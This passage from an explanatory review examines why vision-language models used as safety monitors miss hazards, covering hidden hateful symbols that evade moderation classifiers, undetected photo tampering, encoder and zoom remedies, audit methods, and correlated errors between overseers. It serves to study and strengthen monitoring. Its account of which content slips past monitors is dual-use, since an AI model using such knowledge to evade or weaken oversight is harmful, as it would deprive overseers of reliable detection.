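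Tetteh and Fleming then trained new agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a reward bonus scaled by κ. For comparison, they trained some agents without the bonus, some with κ fixed at its average value, and some with κ values replayed from a different episode. The table gives the catastrophe rate, the study's main measure of failure.

| Training signal | Catastrophe rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No bonus from a VLM | 28.1 |
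| κ from the current frame | 19.2 |
| κ fixed at 0.85 | 17.6 |
| κ replayed from another episode | 21.0 |

The agent had a slightly lower catastrophe rate with a constant bonus, which contains no information about the road, than with the real CLIP score. The apparent safety improvement from CLIP in the first two rows may therefore not depend on any information about the road in CLIP's score. The planned statistical test found that the constant bonus significantly reduced the catastrophe rate compared with no bonus (p = 0.036), although the effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. The difference between the constant bonus and the real score could easily be due to chance, but the experiment can't prove that their effects are equal.

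A bonus can change what an agent learns even if its size does not depend on the current frame. In MetaDrive's overhead view, the researchers found no drop in κ before contact at any of the 51 time steps they examined. The agents trained with the score did better in this simulator even though the score gave no detectable warning of contact there.

Training logs can be misleading in the same way. In the logs of nine racing runs, the VLM bonus made up more than 99% of the total reward. Once the researchers removed the bonus, the agents' returns overlapped with those of agents trained without a VLM.

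### Large shapes masked by local detail

A picture can contain a shape that people recognise from a distance but lose among the details up close. Captions describe the visible scene, so contrastive and captioning pretraining do little to train an encoder to represent such a shape. Commercial models from 2026 had a similar problem with the overlapping phrases described earlier.

Safety monitors can miss a hateful symbol or slur hidden in an ordinary-looking scene. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on 1,571 such images. Human annotators had immediately noticed the hidden content in about two thirds of them. The best classifier flagged 20.9% of the images with slurs and 24.5% of those with symbols. The best VLM flagged 10.2% and 9.0%, respectively, even with a prompt that led it step by step through a search for hidden patterns.

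GPT-4o flagged every slur and symbol in the study when it appeared openly, but at most about 3% of the hidden ones when asked for a yes or no, so a lack of knowledge about hateful symbols doesn't explain the failures. The VLMs also failed on hidden digits, which no safety training would discourage them from naming. The best of them on this test, Gemini 2, scored 9.5%.

Qu and colleagues then examined CLIP, the encoder in several of these systems. Its image vectors clustered by visible scene, regardless of the hidden message, and were closer to descriptions of the scene than to the message. They attribute this partly to training captions that describe only the most obvious content. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test an encoder trained without captions.

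Blurring the images and increasing their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and the best classifier's from 21% to 82%. These figures cover only hateful images, so they don't show how often the same treatment would produce false alarms.

*Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) included harmless images with hidden digits. Its method, Adaptive View Retrieval, makes seven versions of each image, including the original, a blurred one and several that separate foreground from background. A frozen CLIP encoder processes each version. Small trained networks then weight the versions, compare the result with a library of known slurs, symbols and digits, and classify the image as harmful or harmless. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless images.

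| Input to the frozen CLIP encoder | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image only, with trained networks | 79.5 |
| Seven versions, equal weights | 89.1 |
| Seven versions, weights chosen for each image | 93.2 |

The encoder never changed, so the gain from 79.5% to 93.2% must come from how the image is presented and from the networks that combine the versions. The first row shows that CLIP's vector for the original image contains considerable evidence of the hidden content, which ordinary moderation systems do not use. Filters without any trained networks reached at most about 60%, so making the shape more visible isn't enough by itself.

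The method works best when the hidden message is already in the library. Chen and Soydaner report lower performance on unfamiliar families of symbols. Most of the method's remaining errors were missed symbols, especially faint ones.

They also tried the seven versions on a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, with 112 pictures containing hidden words or objects. Accuracy rose from 17.0% to 98.2%, but they counted a picture as correct if the model gave the right answer for any version. A real moderator wouldn't know which of several conflicting answers to believe.

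### Misleading labels and the order of events

A label can contradict the object it is attached to, as when a canister of petrol is marked "water". Training on captions rewards an encoder for reading text in images, so it may give the label too much weight. Many models made such errors in the earlier test with handwritten words, but their task was to name the object. A monitor asked about danger might weigh the label differently.

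Safety can depend on the order of events, as when a worker must switch off a machine before opening its guard. One reason to expect VLMs to make errors about order is that captions seldom mention what came before or after. Another is that many VLMs encode each video frame separately, so a frame's vectors are the same wherever it comes in the sequence, and only later components can represent the order. The timing question in *BD-HazardVLM* doesn't test for these errors, because it uses single images.

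### Traces of tampering

A safety monitor may also have to detect altered photographs. Captions almost never mention faint traces of editing, so training on captions does little to make the encoder preserve them. Resizing can remove these traces before the image reaches the encoder.

*Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao et al., 2026) tested 36 models on 1,507 alterations of famous photographs, film stills and paintings, along with 474 originals. Of the alterations, 1,359 contradict a known fact, for instance by adding a person who had died before the event. The other 148 change something of no factual significance, such as the face of an unnamed bystander.

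When alterations introduced no factual contradiction, no model called altered images fake at a rate more than 7 percentage points above its rate for originals, and 26 of the 36 models called altered images fake less often than originals. This near-complete failure isn't specific to VLMs, since two programs designed to find traces of image generation in the pixels also did little better than chance.

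The models could also reach the answer by spotting factual contradictions. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged 66.3% of all the altered images fake and accepted 94.7% of the originals. It identified the altered element or the contradicted fact in only 46.6% of cases. The figure was 79.2% for objects that did not fit the period and 27.5% for people who could not have been there.

Some of these errors arose after the encoder. The researchers replaced a famous person's face in a photograph with a synthetic one. When the open model Kimi-K3 saw the faces alone, it could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. Yet it judged the full altered photograph authentic in 63.6% of those 55 cases. When asked who was in the picture, it named the original person 62.1% of the time.

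Bao and colleagues suggest that when a model recognises a famous photograph, it relies on its memory of the original. To test this, they cropped some altered photographs to keep the alteration but remove the familiar composition, and told the models the event and date. Kimi-K3's balanced accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.6%. Giving it the same information with the full photograph lowered its accuracy to 61.4%. This reliance on memory should matter less for ordinary pictures, which the model has no memory of.

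According to *TextShield-R1* (2026), VLMs struggle to detect very fine traces of editing and to locate altered text. *ForgeryVCR* (2026) notes that VLMs' explanations can cite irrelevant parts of a scene as evidence of forgery, so a model may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason.

### Evidence for each class of miss

The table marks a class as "shown" if tests in a safety setting found repeated misses of that kind. "Partly shown" means the tests mixed the class with another, found mainly a different error or gave conflicting results. "Only predicted" means the evidence comes from general benchmarks. The labels don't cover the cause of the misses, because no safety test changed the encoder's pretraining objective while keeping the rest of the monitor the same.

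| Class of visual failure | Mechanism that predicts a miss | Evidence from safety settings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent protection | Captions rarely mention absences, and text makes the equipment seem likely | Low scores on distant workers, where small size also plays a part | Partly shown |
| Wrong state or orientation | Encoders confuse such pictures, and captions often omit the difference | Models approved hazards that they could confirm; results on direction are unclear | Partly shown |
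| Wrong count | Captions give few exact numbers | No test in hand | Only predicted |
| Distance and contact | Captions rarely state distances, and certain objects together suggest danger | Mostly false alarms for workers near excavators; a robot judge accepted many failed grasps | Partly shown |
| Small local detail | Resizing and averaging remove detail | Poor results on distant equipment violations, pedestrians and barrels | Shown |
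| Large shape masked by local texture | Captions describe the visible scene | Classifiers flagged at most 24.5% of hidden hateful content, and VLMs at most 10.2% | Shown |
| Label that contradicts its object | Words in images often reappear in captions | No test in hand | Only predicted |
| Order of events | Captions rarely mention order, and many encoders process frames separately | No test in hand | Only predicted |
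| Traces of tampering | Captions don't describe editing traces | Detection at most 7 points above the false-alarm rate when no fact gave the edit away | Shown |

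## Ways to reduce the misses

A construction firm whose monitor misses workers without helmets can change the encoder, train the later parts of the model differently, let the monitor zoom in or add a second monitor. Which of these helps depends on where the monitor loses the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues estimated that 70% to 84% of errors on questions about colour, material and shape were utilisation failures, in which the encoder recorded the detail but the language model didn't use it. On those figures, an encoder that recorded every detail would remove only 16% to 30% of the errors, unless it also made the details easier for the language model to use.

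Earlier sections covered several changes that need fewer resources, such as asking annotators for missing details, judging outputs in pairs, blurring images before moderation and making the verdict depend more on the image.

### Combining encoders

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues tried to repair CLIP's blind spots by mixing its patch vectors with DINOv2's. For each patch, they computed

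mixed vector = α · CLIP vector + (1 − α) · DINOv2 vector

and passed the result through LLaVA's connector. The table shows five of the seven mixtures they trained.

| DINOv2 share (%) | MMVP pairs right (%) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
| 100 | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Answers about visual details improved as DINOv2's share rose to 75%, but the model followed instructions less well. CLIP's vectors are probably easier for a language model to use because OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with text.

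Interleaving avoided this trade-off. Each encoder got its own connector, and the language model received both sets of vectors, alternating between them in their original spatial order. LLaVA then got 16.7% of the pairs right, and its instruction-following score rose slightly to 82.8. This method requires a second encoder and twice as many image vectors (512 instead of 256). The extra vectors alone don't explain the gain, because CLIP with 576 vectors from a larger image scored only 6.0%.

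All these MMVP scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, so part of the improvement may only reflect the model giving the same answer to both pictures less often. The benchmark also favours DINOv2, which separates every pair in it. Interleaving raised the score of the stronger LLaVA-1.5 from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs, but lowered its instruction-following score by two points.

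Jain, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a larger combination in *Elevating Visual Perception in Multimodal LLMs with Visual Embedding Distillation*. They joined CLIP's features with those of three encoders taken from models for depth estimation, segmentation (outlining objects) and image generation. The last row of the table shows their own method, VisPer-LM, which runs only the CLIP encoder.

| Visual input | Depth (%) | Distance (%) | Spatial relation (%) | Counting (%) | Average of seven tests (%) |
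|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.3 | 48.7 | 64.9 | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| CLIP and three other encoders | 75.5 | 54.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 | 56.8 |
| CLIP, with VisPer-LM training | 74.2 | 54.3 | 69.4 | 51.3 | 57.6 |

The first average is calculated from the seven scores, although the paper prints 55.1. Adding encoders helped with depth and position but lowered the counting score by five points. In a speed test with a larger CLIP encoder, adding encoders also cut the number of images processed per second from 9.9 to 5.3.

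A developer can instead choose a single encoder trained to capture more than captions describe. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attached several frozen encoders to the same language model and trained each combination on the same data. On MMVP, scored by question, CLIP reached 60.0%, DINOv2 62.0%, SigLIP 2 69.0% and AIMv2 74.3%. AIMv2 is trained partly to predict image patches, which rewards capturing details that captions omit. But the encoders also differ in resolution and training data, and SigLIP 2 had a slightly higher average over all 17 benchmarks. The paper's main table prints the MMVP scores in another benchmark's row, but its supplement labels them correctly.

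### Visual targets for the language model

VLM training usually rewards only the right words. VisPer-LM adds a second goal during the first training stage. Small predictor networks take vectors from the middle layers of the language model and try to reproduce the features that the depth, segmentation and generation encoders compute for the same image. The loss is

L = L(text) + 0.5 · [L(depth) + L(segmentation) + L(generation)]

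where each term in the brackets grows with the mismatch between predicted and actual features. Lowering these terms requires visual information to survive into the middle layers. At this stage, training changes only the connector, the predictors and a few added tokens, so the method mainly teaches the connector to pass on more of CLIP's output. The three other encoders are unnecessary after training, and the model runs almost as fast as one with CLIP alone.

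The largest gains were close to nine points. Accuracy on spatial relations rose from 57.4% to 66.3% with a SigLIP encoder, and accuracy on depth rose from 62.8% to 71.5% with the larger CLIP encoder. Adding ordinary training data had a similar effect. After Jain and colleagues gave both models an extra training stage with about 663,000 captioned images, the standard model scored higher than VisPer-LM on depth (76.8% versus 75.0%), though VisPer-LM still had a small lead across the four visual tasks.

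Li and colleagues use no outside encoder for their method, LaVer. They hide up to 5% of the image vectors from the language model and train it to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs at those positions when it receives the whole image. This task has its own shortcut, because the predictions become easy if all patches have nearly the same vector. With SigLIP 2, hiding vectors without a safeguard lowered the average score from 55.7 to 53.8. Their safeguard is a penalty on patches that become too similar:

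penalty = Σᵢⱼ max(0, s(i, j) − s′(i, j))²

Here s(i, j) is the cosine similarity of the model's outputs for patches i and j, and s′(i, j) is the same quantity for the copy. The penalty applies only when the model's outputs for two patches are more alike than the copy's, so training can still make them more distinct.

With the penalty, the average rose to 57.9. About a third of the gain over the standard model came from changes to attention and position coding, which raised the average to 56.4 without any hidden vectors. On MMVP, models trained with LaVer answered four more of the 300 questions correctly with SigLIP 2 and 12 more with CLIP. The much larger MMVP gains given in the main text, 6.7 and 12.0 points, are actually the gains on ChartQA. The training stage that uses LaVer took 10% to 13% longer and used 14% to 26% more memory.

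Both methods kept the encoder frozen, so their gains came from better use of its output. Neither paper tested a safety task.

### Zooming in on possible hazards

When the software resizes the whole scaffold photograph, the worker's head shrinks to 13 × 18 pixels. If the monitor instead crops a 448-pixel square around the head from the original and enlarges it to 896 pixels, the head measures 120 × 120 pixels and covers about 73 patches instead of roughly one. After the connector averages the patches, the head fills the area of more than four image vectors, up from a thirteenth of one.

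Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to request such crops. The model outputs the coordinates of a box, receives the enlarged region and can request more before it answers. The training reward is

R = 0.3 · E + 0.1 · F + 0.6 · A

where each part is 0 or 1. E is 1 if a CLIP encoder gives the crop a similarity above 0.4 with at least one term on a list of the image's hazards. F is 1 if the request also has the correct format. A is 1 if a language model that receives only text finds that the answer names a listed hazard and explains the danger.

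The images are synthetic scenes with inconspicuous hazards, such as a faded chemical label. The table shows the percentage of answers that correctly named and explained the hazard.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.1 | 25.0 | 17.9 | 30.0 |
| With zoom, no extra training | 60.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 37.5 |
| With zoom and training | 91.4 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 92.5 |

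The option to zoom helped much less than training did, but training also taught the model what kind of answer the scoring accepts. In one example, the standard model correctly advised against lifting a load without a spotter but got no credit because it didn't refer to the picture. A version trained on the same answers without zoom would show how much the crops contributed. Xu and colleagues compared a method that revises the answer without cropping. It scored 82% to 90%, but its prompts listed the hazards it was supposed to find. They report no false-alarm rate.

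The trained model used about 1.75 crops per image, each of which needs another pass through the encoder. It also selects these crops using the resized picture, in which the hazard may be invisible. Covering the whole picture with crops would avoid this problem, but a 4,000 × 3,000 photograph needs 63 crops of 448 × 448 pixels.

Zooming can't restore a distinction that the encoder doesn't make at any scale. If the encoder produces the same vectors for an open latch and a closed one at every size, the language model can't tell them apart in any crop. Greater resolution alone barely helped with CLIP-blind pairs. LLaVA's MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 6.0% when Tong and colleagues increased its image width from 224 to 336 pixels. The CLIP-based reward may have a related weakness, because CLIP largely ignores negation. A crop of a worker wearing a helmet could earn the reward for finding "a worker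 without a helmet".

A written hint can direct a model's attention without cropping the image. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to write up to three hints about where the relevant evidence is or which alternatives to compare. The hints raised the accuracy of three small commercial models by 3.8 to 7.7 points on a test of everyday photographs. The method needs no access to the models' weights, so a firm could use it with a closed overseer. But the model that writes the hints also sees the image, so a hint may supply a detail that the overseer's encoder missed.

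### Audits that separate seeing from guessing

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a remedy made a monitor use the right evidence. Minimal pairs, in which two frames differ only in whether one worker has a helmet, are more informative. Suppose two monitors each recognise the difference in 60% of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the first always answers "helmet" and the second guesses at random. Both label 80% of the frames correctly, but they differ in how many pairs they get completely right:

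first monitor: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%

second monitor: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%

An auditor who has both scores can therefore detect that the first monitor gives a fixed answer. The audit also needs pairs that differ in something harmless, such as the colour of a jacket. If the verdict changes for these pairs too, the monitor may be reacting to traces of the editing.

A blank-image control measures how much of a score comes from the question alone. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) describes this test on about 263,000 video questions. Without the video, GPT-5 mini answered 31% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 25%. At least one of these two models or Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 45% of the questions, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. An auditor should remove questions that models can answer without the visual input, or subtract the blank-image score.

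A model can pass this control and still ignore the detail in question. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* proposes blurring only the region that the question is about and measuring

sensitivity = KL(answer probabilities with the original ‖ answer probabilities with the blurred region)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities don't change. In 200 samples given to Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left the sensitivity below 0.05 in only 6% of cases, but blurring the relevant region did so in 41.5%. Across six models and three benchmarks, the share for the relevant region ranged from 40% to 97%.

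Low sensitivity doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 15% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, it made errors on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth and none of the most sensitive fifth. A firm would have to check what low sensitivity means for its own task before using it to reject verdicts.

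Placebo captions change the text while the image stays the same. Tetteh and Fleming used them to show that a driving score responded more to the racetrack setting than to safety. The firm could replace "a worker without a helmet" in turn with the opposite statement, an absurd statement about the same worker, and a statement about an unrelated scene. If the first two produce nearly the same scores as the original, the monitor is recognising the building site rather than the missing helmet.

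| Audit | What the firm changes | Result if the monitor uses the worker's head | Result if it relies on other cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | Only the helmet | The verdict changes correctly | The verdict stays the same or changes at random |
| Blank image | The whole picture | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy may stay above chance |
| Local blur | Only the head | The answer probabilities shift | The probabilities barely move |
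| Placebo caption | The description of the hazard | Scores follow the meaning | Scores follow the general scene |

If the monitor fails, the firm still needs a probe to find out whether the encoder is at fault.

### Adding a second overseer

Suppose two overseers each miss 30% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss the same hazards, both miss 30%, and the second adds nothing. For cases in between,

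P(both miss) = m² + r · m(1 − m) = 0.09 + 0.21r

where m is each overseer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how strongly the errors of 17 VLMs from eight model families correlate on the general test VQAv2. The average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The table applies these figures to 100 hazards.

| Pair of overseers | Correlation | Hazards both miss | First overseer's misses that the second catches |
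|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Different families | 0.53 | 20 | 10 |
| Same family | 0.67 | 23 | 7 |
| Identical misses | 1 | 30 | 0 |

By this estimate, an overseer from another family catches a third of the first one's misses, about half as many as an overseer with independent misses would. The true figure for safety images could be higher or lower. Unclear questions and disputed answers in VQAv2 also make models fail together, regardless of their vision. Accepting an alarm from either overseer increases false alarms. If each raises one on 10% of safe images, the pair raises one on 19% when the false alarms are independent.

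Adding overseers helps less than their number suggests. If every pair of models has correlation r, n models are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. At r = 0.53, this never exceeds 1.9, however many models the firm adds. Bugaud used a different measure, based on the whole pattern of correlations, and got 2.9 votes for the 17 models. Text judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide about 3.5 independent votes, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven families provide 2.0 to 2.5.

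Bugaud proposes combining the answers within each model family into one before the families vote. On the 2.5% of questions where the best single model was right but the majority was wrong, family voting got 26% right, while an ordinary weighted vote got none. However, family voting lost 1.5 points on a much larger group of easy questions. A version that gives stronger families more weight raised overall accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2%. The method needs no extra computation once all the models have answered.

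Commercial models from different companies also share errors. Hou and colleagues compared GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, counting a question as an error only if a model failed it three times. Both models in a pair failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them failed. If the two make the same number of errors, each shares about half of its errors with the other. A small classifier could partly predict the errors from the image and question before the model answered. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, it flagged 76% of the errors, and 41% of its flags were correct. A firm could send flagged images to a person instead of to another VLM, though many of these checks would be unnecessary.

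Replacing both overseers with stronger models could reduce the total number of misses but increase the proportion of those misses that the two share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models agree more often on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture, and also when they are more accurate.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a shared vision encoder. Models within each of Bugaud's families also share training data and other design choices. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reports that models from different families tend to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.37, and attributes this to contrastive pretraining. But the study doesn't include models with other encoders for comparison, and questions that are easy to answer from text would produce the same overlap.

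A direct test would be to build four monitors by combining each of two encoders with each of two language models, run them on the same minimal pairs, and count the hazards that any two monitors both miss. If monitors with the same encoder miss more of the same hazards than monitors with the same language model, the firm should choose a second overseer with a different encoder.
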